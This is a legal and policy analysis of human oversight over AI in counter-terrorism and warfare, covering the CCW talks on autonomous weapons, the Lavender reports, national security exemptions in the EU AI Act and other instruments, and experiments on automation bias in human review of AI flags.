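Whether a commander may approve an attack in advance should depend on the target. A warship will still be a military object tomorrow, but a person's status depends on individual facts and can change in seconds, for instance if a wounded fighter surrenders. A captain can responsibly decide in advance to intercept missiles, but a general could hardly approve in advance a month of attacks on unnamed people across a city. In its working paper, the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons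 against people would not carry a significant risk of violations.

The duty to verify also applies to each attack. A commander who approves a list of names in October has not verified who is in a particular house in December. Existing law therefore requires a person to take responsibility for verifying the target of each attack on a nominated individual, although software can help. The law does not specify how long that person must spend, what evidence they must see, or whether a second person must check their work.

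### The negotiations on autonomous weapons

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. On 4 September 2026, the CCW's group of government experts adopted by consensus a report containing elements for a future instrument.

The experts describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The lawyer Aurel Sari quotes the full definition and discusses its scope in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair said the test was what a system can do, whatever its designers intended.

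The draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The September report uses "control and human judgment", which states say is needed to comply with the law of armed conflict. The change in word order could matter because "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". A government might argue that software can exercise control as long as a person made a judgement at some point. Italy told a preparatory meeting that the control and judgement may be direct or indirect, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey put on record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

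The report includes some measures to put control and judgement into practice, but negotiators weakened the text to reach consensus. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair said on 3 September that he had removed one paragraph because some delegations objected to the word "shall", which suggested a treaty. Brazil complained that the final version no longer required systems to be reliable and predictable or their use to be traceable. These omissions matter for oversight because an officer cannot exercise much judgement over a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict.

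The ICRC had wanted two further rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry civilians in the afternoon. Neither rule appeared in the draft the ICRC reviewed in August. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless judged the September text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

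The CCW's review conference in November did not agree to start those negotiations. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), it gave the experts two more years, through 2028, to work out an international instrument. States will decide only then whether the instrument should be binding. The CCW works by consensus among its 128 parties, so opposition from the United States and Russia was enough to block a treaty mandate, even though campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

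The main positions differ more on legal form than on whether people should have a role:

- **The ICRC** wants a treaty. ICRC (2026) regretted the outcome of the conference, and on 3 December ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for a ban on systems that target people.
- **The United States** praised the experts' wording on control and human judgement. It wants more work on how existing law applies, and voluntary exchanges about what each state does. At the conference it favoured non-binding norms.
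- **Russia** says human control is important but that each state should choose its forms and methods. It sees no convincing case for new restrictions and argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm.
- **China** welcomed the report and supports developing rules by consensus. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed banning only "unacceptable" systems, whose features include that nobody can stop them once they have started.
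- **India** supports the agreed elements but wants more time for deliberation. It opposes parallel rules made elsewhere and anything that would stigmatise the technology.

A drafter can cite the September report as evidence that even the major military powers connect human judgement with compliance, but not as a source of obligation. States that want a binding rule before 2029 will probably have to make it outside the CCW, and without the powers most likely to use these weapons.

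### US policy and the understanding with China

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States has explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and does not necessarily mean manual control. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

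The directive therefore regulates the design and approval of weapons more than individual strikes. It is department policy, not a statute, so a defence secretary can change it without Congress's approval. The 2023 version was still the reference text in February 2026, when OpenAI cited it in describing its agreement with the department.

After President Trump and President Xi of China discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower but firmer understanding, published by the White House, that humans should control the decision to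 use nuclear weapons.

Bessent's wording is broader than the CCW's in one respect, because "military decisions" would include choosing targets with the help of software. But a person can be "involved" in a decision by glancing at a screen, so even a written version would do little without more detail.

### Why target nomination software escapes the drafts

The CCW description covers systems that can engage a target without human intervention. If software proposes a target, an officer approves it and a pilot drops the bomb, people have intervened at least twice, so the software is a decision-support system, which the CCW elements were not written to regulate. The experts do not say how much an officer must do for approval to count as intervention, so a single click may be enough.

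Sari identifies a partial exception. An earlier draft covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon, but the final version requires only that they be "operating together" with it. Intelligence software that sends its results to an autonomous weapon might therefore count as part of the weapon system. The chair said the new wording meant much the same as the old. On either reading, software that sends its results only to an officer would normally not count as part of the weapon system.

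The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would not close this gap either, because it also applies only to autonomous weapons. A non-binding declaration on responsible military use of AI, launched by the United States in 2023, does cover decision-support systems. States that endorse it undertake to train personnel to understand the limits of such systems and to reduce the risk of automation bias, but it does not require anyone to review each nomination.

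### Lavender as a test case

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an account of a system called Lavender. Their reporter, Yuval Abraham, had interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. The officers said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it had marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

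The officers said that, early in the war, the army approved the use of these lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were correct. If 10% of the whole list was wrong, that would be about 3,700 people. Those wrongly marked reportedly included police and civil defence workers, people who shared a name with a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. Nadia was stopped at the border because of the same mistake about a phone, but here it could lead to an air strike.

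One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each nomination, mainly to check that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. Officers did not have to examine the intelligence behind the score. Sources also said the army had at times accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a junior militant. Another system alerted the army when a marked man entered his family home, but sometimes he had left by the time the bomb fell.

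The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that officers assessed each strike individually for expected military advantage and civilian harm.

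Both accounts are hard to verify. The officers were anonymous and may have seen only part of the process, and the military has not released the records that would show what reviewers did. The denial is harder to accept in full because, in a February 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 described using machine learning to find new members of armed groups from data about known ones. The Guardian later examined a recording of the talk, in which he also said that people, not the software, made the decisions.

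If the officers' account is accurate, the reviews fell far short of what the law required. Checking that someone is a man does not show whether he is a fighter. If the army had time to wait for the men to go home before attacking, it could hardly say that more checking was not feasible. A general allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths would not replace weighing the advantage of each attack. By bombing houses without checking again that the man was there, the army would also have lost its chance to call off strikes that no longer had a target.

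The 10% error rate would not by itself determine whether a strike was lawful, because the law of armed conflict sets no maximum error rate. Soldiers often act on uncertain information. But an army that knows one name in ten is wrong has a specific reason to doubt every name until someone checks it. In 2006, Israel's Supreme Court required well-founded information and careful verification before an attack on a civilian suspected of taking part in hostilities. President Obama's 2013 policy for US strikes outside active war zones required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt.

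If the military's account is accurate, its procedures included the individual assessment that the law requires, and any violation would depend on what happened in particular strikes. On both accounts a person approved the target, so Lavender would fall outside the CCW text under negotiation. This would be true even if the check took only 20 seconds, the detail that makes the officers' account so troubling.

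## Whether to cover national security, and in which legal instrument

Many AI laws have a national security exemption, which excludes counter-terrorism systems more directly than the CCW text does. A drafter has to decide whether to include one before writing anything about reviewers, since an exempt agency can ignore the other provisions.

### How existing laws word the exemption

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest exemption. Article 2(3), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. It also excludes AI systems in so far as anyone sells, installs or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion applies to any type of entity, so a contractor working for an intelligence service gets the same exemption as the service itself.

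The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exempt systems as "exclusively designed" for these purposes, which makes the exemption sound narrower than it is. Recital 24, in the explanatory preamble of the text published by the Council of the European Union, says a system sold for civilian or police work also falls outside the Act when an agency uses it for national security.

Live facial recognition shows what the exemption removes. Under the Act, police who want to scan faces in a public place to prevent a terrorist attack need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start scanning without it, but they must apply within 24 hours. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based on the match alone. None of these rules would apply to an intelligence service using the same cameras for national security.

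Under article 3(2) of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, by contrast, a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law, including human rights law. Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether. According to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the convention's explanatory report names the ICCPR and the European Convention on Human Rights among the obligations that still apply.

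The two clauses differ less in practice than their wording suggests. An EU regulation cannot override the ICCPR, so human rights law also continues to apply under the AI Act's full exclusion. Under either clause, Nadia could argue that her detention was arbitrary, but she could not rely on any AI-specific duty. The convention's wording gives her lawyers one more argument, that a state which violates human rights has not met the condition for the exemption. A government would answer that "with the understanding that" is weaker than "provided that". A drafter who wants a real condition should use "provided that".

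Convention 108+, the modernised version of the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, has no general exemption for security agencies. Article 11 lists the provisions from which a state may depart, including the right not to face a significant decision based solely on automated processing without having one's views considered. Each exception must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. Even if a state lifts the restriction on automated decisions, its security and defence processing must remain subject to "independent and effective review and supervision" under domestic law.

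The GDPR and the EU directive on police data do not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, and their preambles count national security among those activities. Where the GDPR does apply, a separate clause, article 23, lets states restrict people's rights for security reasons if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

| Instrument | Effect of the security clause | Status |
|---|---|---|
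| AI Act, article 2(3) | Full exclusion | In force since August 2024, but most duties for police and border systems start on 2 December 2027 |
| Framework Convention on AI, article 3 | No duty to apply the treaty to national security; defence excluded | Opened for signature in September 2024; needs five ratifications to take effect and binds only states that ratify |
| Convention 108+, article 11 | Listed exceptions, with independent supervision kept | Needs 38 ratifications and was still short of them in 2025; the 1981 treaty applies meanwhile |
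| GDPR and police data directive | Exclusion where EU law does not reach | Both have applied since May 2018 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set the 2027 date by postponing the duties for high-risk systems, including the human oversight requirement in article 14, by 16 months. Legislators amended other parts of article 2 but left the security exclusion unchanged. Models already on the market by the new date can stay in use without meeting these duties unless their design changes significantly, but the 2024 Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. The Act's original prohibitions have applied since February 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

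### La Quadrature du Net and the limits of the security argument

In October 2020, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a challenge by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, and others. French law required telecoms companies to keep records of everyone's communications and analyse them automatically to detect terrorist threats. Several governments argued that EU law did not apply to these measures, because the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state.

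The court disagreed. As Verfassungsblog explains, the exclusion covers only what the state does by itself. When a government makes private companies process data in a field that EU law regulates, EU law applies even if the aim is national security. Passenger screening depends on data from airlines, so a government could not exempt Nadia's flag from EU data protection law just by calling it a security matter.

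The judges defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society against activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country. But they distinguished a serious threat that is present or foreseeable from the general and permanent risk of crime and disorder, which belongs to public security. This distinction is hard to apply in practice because a vendor selling a system cannot know whether the threat will be specific or general when an analyst uses it.

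The judgment also set conditions for the French analysis itself. A state may have everyone's traffic and location data analysed automatically only while it faces a serious threat of this kind, and a court or independent body must be able to check that claim and give a binding decision. A person must re-examine the result before the authorities act against anyone the software picks out. The court thus applied individual review to an intelligence programme, which makes it hard to argue that such review is incompatible with intelligence work. France's highest administrative court found in April 2021 that the threat still justified general retention, but told the government to reassess the threat regularly.

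The ruling leaves a large gap. An agency can still fall outside EU law if it intercepts signals with its own equipment and requires nothing of a company.

Verfassungsblog also argues that the AI Act contradicts this case law by exempting private entities along with public ones. That is open to doubt, because the court was interpreting a privacy law that already covered the telecoms companies, and legislators may choose not to regulate a subject in a new law. It is safer to say that data protection law still applies to a company's data, whatever the AI Act excludes.

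### The case for exemption

EU legislators gave their reasons in recital 24: national security is the member states' responsibility, security work has specific operational needs and its own national rules, and public international law is the better framework for lethal force.

Intelligence officials can add more practical reasons. A published rule on what an analyst must check may reveal to a suspect what the system looks for, and the records needed to prove compliance can leak. In a search for a bomb, an hour of paperwork could lead to deaths.

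Dependence on allies is probably the strongest reason for excluding national security. Intelligence services usually share material on condition that the recipient does not disclose it without permission. In 2010, an English court published seven paragraphs on what US officials had told British agencies about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a detainee. British ministers later said the case had damaged allies' confidence, and in 2013 Parliament gave courts wider powers to hear secret evidence in closed sessions. A small country that gets most of its terrorist leads from a larger ally has good reason to fear any rule that lets outsiders see shared intelligence.

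Supporters of exemption also argue that hostile states would not follow the rule, so it would slow down only the governments that obey it. Some countries already have strong controls. In the UK, a minister and a senior judge must normally both approve a warrant to intercept communications. A separate AI rule could duplicate that work or confuse officers about which procedure to follow.

AI could also improve counter-terrorism. Investigators traditionally work outwards from known suspects, whereas AI can search a large population's data for unknown threats. *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism* (2019), a Chatham House paper, argues that well-regulated prediction could help states protect the right to life and make their counter-terrorism work more proportionate and less discriminatory. It warns that existing limits can make these tools less useful without adequately protecting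 rights.

Most of these arguments support a carefully designed rule better than they support an exemption. Secrecy and allies' conditions are reasons to restrict who may inspect a file, for example to judges with security clearance. Urgency is a reason to allow approval afterwards, as the AI Act does for facial recognition. The Chatham House paper makes the benefits depend on a "robust legal and policy framework" that limits how officials may act on the results. A rule about when officers may detain a traveller protects people from their own government, so it is valuable even if hostile states do not adopt it. The argument about hostile states is stronger in war, where an enemy that attacks faster gains an advantage.

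Existing controls are a good answer where they cover the right step. But a warrant usually authorises the collection of data, and an agency may train a model on that data and begin to act on its flags years later.

### The case against exemption

Staff of Privacy International and Statewatch, writing in Just Security, object that domestic law seems to constrain AI less as the risks to human rights increase. Detailed duties apply to AI used in hiring, while none may apply to AI that helps decide whom to detain or kill. They argue that security uses need stricter controls than other uses because the possible harm is greater. Saul is more moderate and objects only to excessive exceptions.

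Critics also worry about how broadly governments will apply the exemption. EU states share no common definition of national security, and Verfassungsblog points to the Pegasus spyware scandal as a precedent for governments using national security to avoid EU oversight. Civil society groups expect some governments to stretch the term to cover ordinary border work. Statewatch's *Cop out security exemptions in the Artificial Intelligence Act* found that studies for EU institutions had considered using AI to detect "irregular travelling patterns" and to assign asylum seekers to detention centres, though Statewatch knew of no current use for either purpose.

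The gravest uses of AI carry the fewest duties under laws written specifically for AI, but not under law in general. The right to life and the law of armed conflict impose stricter duties on a target nomination than any AI law imposes on a hiring tool. Those older duties leave open the details of review, which an AI law could supply. If the AI law exempts national security, those details will not apply in the cases where a mistake does the most damage.

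It is better to cover security agencies and allow exceptions to particular duties, as Convention 108+ does. The UK has shown that this is workable. Part 4 of its Data Protection Act 2018 applies to MI5, MI6 and GCHQ and restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The services can set aside many of its provisions where national security requires, and a minister's certificate is conclusive proof of that need unless a tribunal quashes it on appeal. A drafter could improve on this model by making each certificate expire after a fixed period and requiring the minister to name the duty it lifts and give the supervisor a reason.

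### Scope by agency, by purpose or by effect

A rule can define its scope by naming agencies, describing purposes or listing effects on people. These methods differ in how they treat dual-use systems, which serve both security and civilian or police work.

Suppose a contractor runs one face-matching system for both a country's border police and its intelligence service. An airport camera matches Nadia's face to an intelligence watch-list, and the intelligence service asks the border police to stop her.

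| Scope | Result in Nadia's case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| By agency | The rule covers the border police but not the intelligence service; the contractor's position is unclear unless the text mentions contractors | A government can move the system to an exempt agency |
| By purpose | The rule exempts the search as national security work, but may cover the stop as border control | The agency describes its own purpose, often in secret |
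| By effect | Someone must review the match before the stop, whoever ran the search | The text must list the effects, and officials will dispute those at the edges |

The AI Act defines its national security exemption mainly by purpose. Under recital 24, a company that sells a system for both security and police work must make it comply with the Act, but an agency that uses it for national security remains exempt. Verfassungsblog predicts that such suppliers will develop two versions, one compliant and one not. Under the recital, they could also sell one compliant version to both customers, which is probably cheaper. The intelligence service's system would then have a good logging function, but the Act would not require the service to switch it on.

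Under Recital 24, a system also comes back within the Act if someone uses it outside national security, even temporarily. Nadia could argue that this happened when the border police acted on the match. The government would reply that the police were only helping with a security operation. Both descriptions would be partly true, and a court might take years to decide between them.

Defining the rule's scope by effect avoids this dispute. It follows the reasoning in SCHUFA, where the court considered what a credit score did to the applicant, whatever the credit agency called it. It also works in the contractor's case, because the duty attaches to the action against Nadia regardless of who owns the software. A scope clause could read: "This Part applies to any public authority, and to anyone acting for one, that relies on the output of an automated system as a reason to stop, search, detain,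 place under targeted surveillance, refuse travel to or use force against a person."

The list has to include targeted surveillance because many intelligence flags lead to no other measure. The case for individual review is weaker for surveillance than for the other measures, so the clause should cover it without requiring the same check at the same moment. Purpose can then play a smaller role, for instance in deciding which supervisor may see the file.

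The words "use force" cover target nominations, and many states would resist that coverage most. A drafter who expects opposition should put the rules on armed conflict in a separate part, so that a government can accept the rules on borders and policing without waiting for agreement on armed conflict.

### Policy in the United States and the United Kingdom

The US test described earlier, under which an AI use is high impact if its output is a principal basis for a weighty decision, comes from an April 2025 memorandum by the White House budget office. The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence work and weapons.

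President Biden had dealt with those systems in an October 2024 memorandum and an accompanying framework. The framework banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights. It classed others as high impact, including labelling someone a known or suspected terrorist where this could affect their safety, liberty or ability to enter the country. High-impact uses required testing, risk assessment and trained human operators, although senior officials could waive these requirements. The terrorist-label category comes close to defining scope by a system's effect on people, and the administration wrote it for its own national security agencies.

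In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's general order on AI and told officials to review the measures taken under it. The 2024 framework's status should therefore be confirmed before it is cited as current policy. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic suggests a move towards fewer limits set in advance. The framework's wording is a useful model, but its legal form is a poor one because it is executive policy, as are Biden's order and the department's directive on autonomous weapons.

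The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill on 14 September 2026. According to Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee wants to ban some uses of AI, require prior approval for other high-risk systems, and create a single independent regulator that can impose sanctions. The committee also says that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself amount to meaningful human involvement.

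The announcement does not address whether the bill should cover the intelligence services. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee credits the government with important steps to reduce some risks, "especially around national security". Its examples of harm include profiling prisoners and scanning faces in public places, which are close to counter-terrorism work. A drafter can cite the committee on prior approval and weak human review, but not as an opponent of a security exemption.

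Ministers were due to respond by 14 November but had not done so by 1 December, when Big Brother Watch, Privacy International and other groups signed the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). The signatories want a bill with no exemptions that would weaken the protection of rights, and they want the UK to ratify the Framework Convention. These demands are in tension because the Convention exempts national security, although Parliament could go further than the treaty requires. The government's earlier plans were much narrower. In October 2025, a witness told the committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that ministers had described the scope of their promised bill as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

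### What resolution 2396 shows about the Security Council

The Security Council has already made part of this technology compulsory. In resolution 2396, adopted unanimously in December 2017, it decided that all UN members "shall develop the capability to collect, process and analyse" passenger name records. The resolution also requires watch-lists of known and suspected terrorists. It does not require AI, but a state that has to analyse every air passenger's bookings will eventually consider automating more of that work.

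The Council did not specify who must check a match, but it asked the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, to set a standard for passenger records. Under the standard, which has applied since 2021, states are not to make decisions with significant adverse effects on people based solely on automated processing of these records. This is the closest thing to a worldwide rule on human involvement in passenger screening, although a state can notify the agency that its practice differs.

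Azerbaijan's experience shows the danger of building surveillance capability before safeguards. Just Security reports that the UN travel programme gave the country legal and legislative help and took part in opening its passenger information centre in 2022. Amnesty International later reported that the authorities had imprisoned 300 political activists, at least 25 of them journalists. goTravel did not directly contribute to those arrests and was not yet live in the country when the Just Security article appeared. The article argues that UN support still lent legitimacy to the government's travel surveillance and helped it build the infrastructure.

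The Security Council can add safeguards. In 2009 it created an ombudsperson to examine requests to be removed from its al-Qaeda sanctions list, after the EU's Court of Justice struck down EU measures implementing a listing. Neither the ombudsperson nor the commission that checks Interpol's files reviews watch-lists that states share directly with each other.

### Choosing the instrument

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Enforcement | Would states accept it? |
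|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty or protocol | States that ratify it | Usually reports to a committee; a court only if the text provides for one | Some would, but probably not the leading military powers |
| Security Council resolution | All UN members | UN experts assess compliance; travellers have no court to go to | Needs nine of 15 votes and no veto |
| National statute | Agencies and companies under that state's law | Courts, regulators, penalties | Depends on one parliament |
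| Procurement conditions | The agency and its supplier | Withheld payment, termination, contract claims | Easiest to adopt and easiest to drop |

A protocol to the Framework Convention could remove or narrow article 3(2) for the states that joined it. But governments negotiated the exemption only recently and would have to change their minds. The talks on autonomous weapons and on business and human rights have gone on for more than a decade without producing a treaty. Governments still face some political pressure to agree on common rules. In September 2026, Türk urged them to agree on "red lines" for AI and to set up independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines' as nations compete* (2026). A small group of willing states could adopt a short protocol faster than a global conference could, and the protocol could bar them from passing flags to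 states that lack individual review.

A Security Council resolution would have the widest reach, and one paragraph requiring individual review before detention would be enough to fill the gap that resolution 2396 left. But China, France, Russia, the UK and the US can each veto it. The Council also has no court, and the resolution would bind states that lack independent judges to apply it. A more realistic aim is to add the review requirement when the Council next renews or extends its rules on passenger data.

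Procurement conditions can take effect with the next contract. A ministry could refuse to buy a system that cannot log who reviewed each flag. But the buyer is also the body that needs controlling, so it can waive any conditions it finds inconvenient. A traveller usually has no right to sue under a contract between a ministry and its supplier.

A national statute is the best place for the main duty. It can cover the intelligence service, the border police and the contractor, and it can give Nadia a claim in court. Its reach ends at the border, so it cannot make a foreign agency review the names that agency supplies, but it can forbid domestic officers to detain anyone because of a foreign flag until one of them has reviewed it. The ministry can put the same requirements into its contracts while the bill is before parliament. Once enacted, the statute would give other states a tested text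 to copy into a protocol.

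## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

A statute can require an analyst to review every flag before an officer acts on it, but the review helps travellers only if analysts notice when a flag is wrong. Experiments and police records give some idea of how often they do.

### An invented example

In this invented example, ten million people fly into a country in a year, and 100 of them are real terrorist suspects. The screening system flags 90 of the 100, but it also flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. Even with that low error rate, fewer than 1% of the roughly 10,090 flags the agency receives are correct.

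Spending 30 minutes on each flag would take about 5,045 hours, roughly a year's work for three analysts. At 20 seconds per flag, the time one Israeli officer reported for Lavender, the same flags would take 56 hours. An agency with so few flags has no good financial excuse for hasty review. But if the system flagged 1% of passengers, spending 30 minutes on each flag would take about 50,000 hours, or a year's work for about 30 analysts.

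What the reviewers achieve depends on how many false flags they wrongly approve. This table assumes that they approve all 90 correct ones.

| False flags that reviewers approve | Innocent people officers act against | Share of those people who are real suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 1,000 | 8% |
| 1% | About 100 | 47% |
| 0.1% | About 10 | 90% |

In this example, reviewers who catch 99% of the false flags still send officers after more innocent people than suspects. That may be tolerable if the officer only asks two questions at a desk, but not if the officer detains people. The example supports the view of OHCHR and Privacy International that an AI assessment should not be the sole basis for reasonable suspicion.

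Reviewers can also dismiss correct flags. If they dismiss 10% of them, they miss nine suspects in addition to the ten the software missed.

### Aircraft identification and military advice

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to overlook a danger because the machine gave no warning. Armed forces have experienced both this and the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice.

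In 2003, US Patriot missile units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to faults in automated tracking and identification, and partly to a habit of defaulting to automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected that result under extreme stress.

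Horowitz and Kahn tested this in a 2022 experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide, from the shape of the wings and tail, whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice that supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

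People who knew the least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. The differences are modest, and the figures measure how often people switched answers, not how often they were wrong. Still, people with some familiarity relied on AI more than those with the least, which is a reason to doubt that an agency can fix the problem with a half-day course.

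Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. If analysts approved false flags at the cadets' 8.3% rate, officers in the invented example would act against about 830 innocent people a year.

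The result is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training reduces automation bias. The academy selects its students, who knew more about AI than the civilians and took the test three years later. Nobody has shown that tired officers in wartime would do as well. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants never had to spot something the system had missed.

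Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because, judging by the number of trials, it appears to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right.

An experiment like this also leaves out the reviewer's organisation. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army's procedures can require officers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, so an officer who follows them will repeat the system's errors even without any personal bias. They think early reports that officers had only seconds to review Lavender's nominations were probably wrong, and that the problem was the confidence level commanders had agreed to accept.

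### When most flags are wrong

Most research on automation bias uses machines that are usually right. A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. An analyst who has confirmed 500 correct matches in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

Counter-terrorism screening often has the opposite problem. In the invented example, an analyst would see about 111 false flags for each correct one, and might start dismissing flags out of habit. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause people to stop using a warning system properly. A test of reviewers should therefore mix wrong and correct flags in roughly the proportions they see at work. A test in which half the flags are correct would be a poor measure of how an analyst behaves when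 hardly any are.

EU analysts did reject most of the passenger matches they reviewed, but nobody knows how many of the matches they approved were wrong.

### Comparing faces

People judging whether two photographs show the same stranger get 10% to 30% of pairs wrong on standard tests, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, while the best software is often more than 99.9% accurate. The same research group earlier found that people working with a simulated system did worse than the system alone. They overturned correct decisions and missed errors.

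A law that requires a person to check each face match may therefore make the results worse, at least with good photographs, if the reviewer only compares the two faces. The reviewer is more useful for checking facts the software did not consider, such as the person's name or whether they were in prison on the day of the crime.

The software's answer also influences what reviewers think they see. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed people pairs of faces with a label that already gave an answer, much as a passport gate does. Across three experiments, accuracy fell when the label was wrong. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* found that when face masks made the task harder, reviewers relied more on the algorithm but remained just as confident, so asking analysts whether they are sure is a poor safeguard.

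Impostors are rare at passport gates, so Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, made only 10% of their face pairs mismatches. Participants who saw only the software's verdict leaned towards "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. Those who saw a similarity score were equally accurate overall but did not lean towards "match". No participant was as accurate as the software, which was right every time in this experiment.

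Investigators often face a harder task, because the software gives them a list of people who all look like the suspect. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested this with a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors on more than half of the searches for adults and more than 60% of those for children. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, were 20 percentage points more accurate.

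Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 American adults to find a robber among three candidates, all presumably innocent. The software's supposed confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 were assigned to the faces at random, but participants rated the face with the highest score as most similar to the robber, at 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.2 for the face with the lowest score.

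Participants picked each of the three candidates about equally often, so the scores did not change their choices. More worryingly, 110 of the 149 named somebody, and only 37 correctly answered "none of them". In a second task, participants most often picked the man whose file mentioned similar past crimes, although that detail was also random. The participants were volunteers recruited online, and most failed an attention check, so the exact rates should not be applied to police officers.

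The same influence can affect professionals. Stewart and Kukucka describe an earlier study in which researchers secretly shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print came first and more often declared it a match, whether it was or not. The label "suspected terrorist" beside a watch-list photograph could have a similar effect.

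### Risk scores and written summaries

Reviewers can check a face match by comparing the two faces, but they have much less to check when a system predicts that someone will commit a crime. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson in which judges in Kentucky first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old practice. An agency that tests its reviewers only in the month it installs a system could therefore get a misleading result.

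Having a language model summarise the file and explain why someone is a risk may not help reviewers catch errors. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested this kind of help with predictions of whether offenders would reoffend and of people's income. Adding a language model's analysis made no significant difference to participants' accuracy or to how often they followed wrong predictions.

Explanations can also make reviewers worse. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports experiments in which people checked facts with various kinds of AI help. When the AI was wrong, showing its verdict with evidence and reasoning cut the odds of a correct answer by more than half compared with no help. Showing the verdict alone, or giving help without a verdict, caused no statistically significant fall. Reviewers may therefore be more likely to miss a wrong flag when it comes with a fluent explanation than when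 they see the flag alone.

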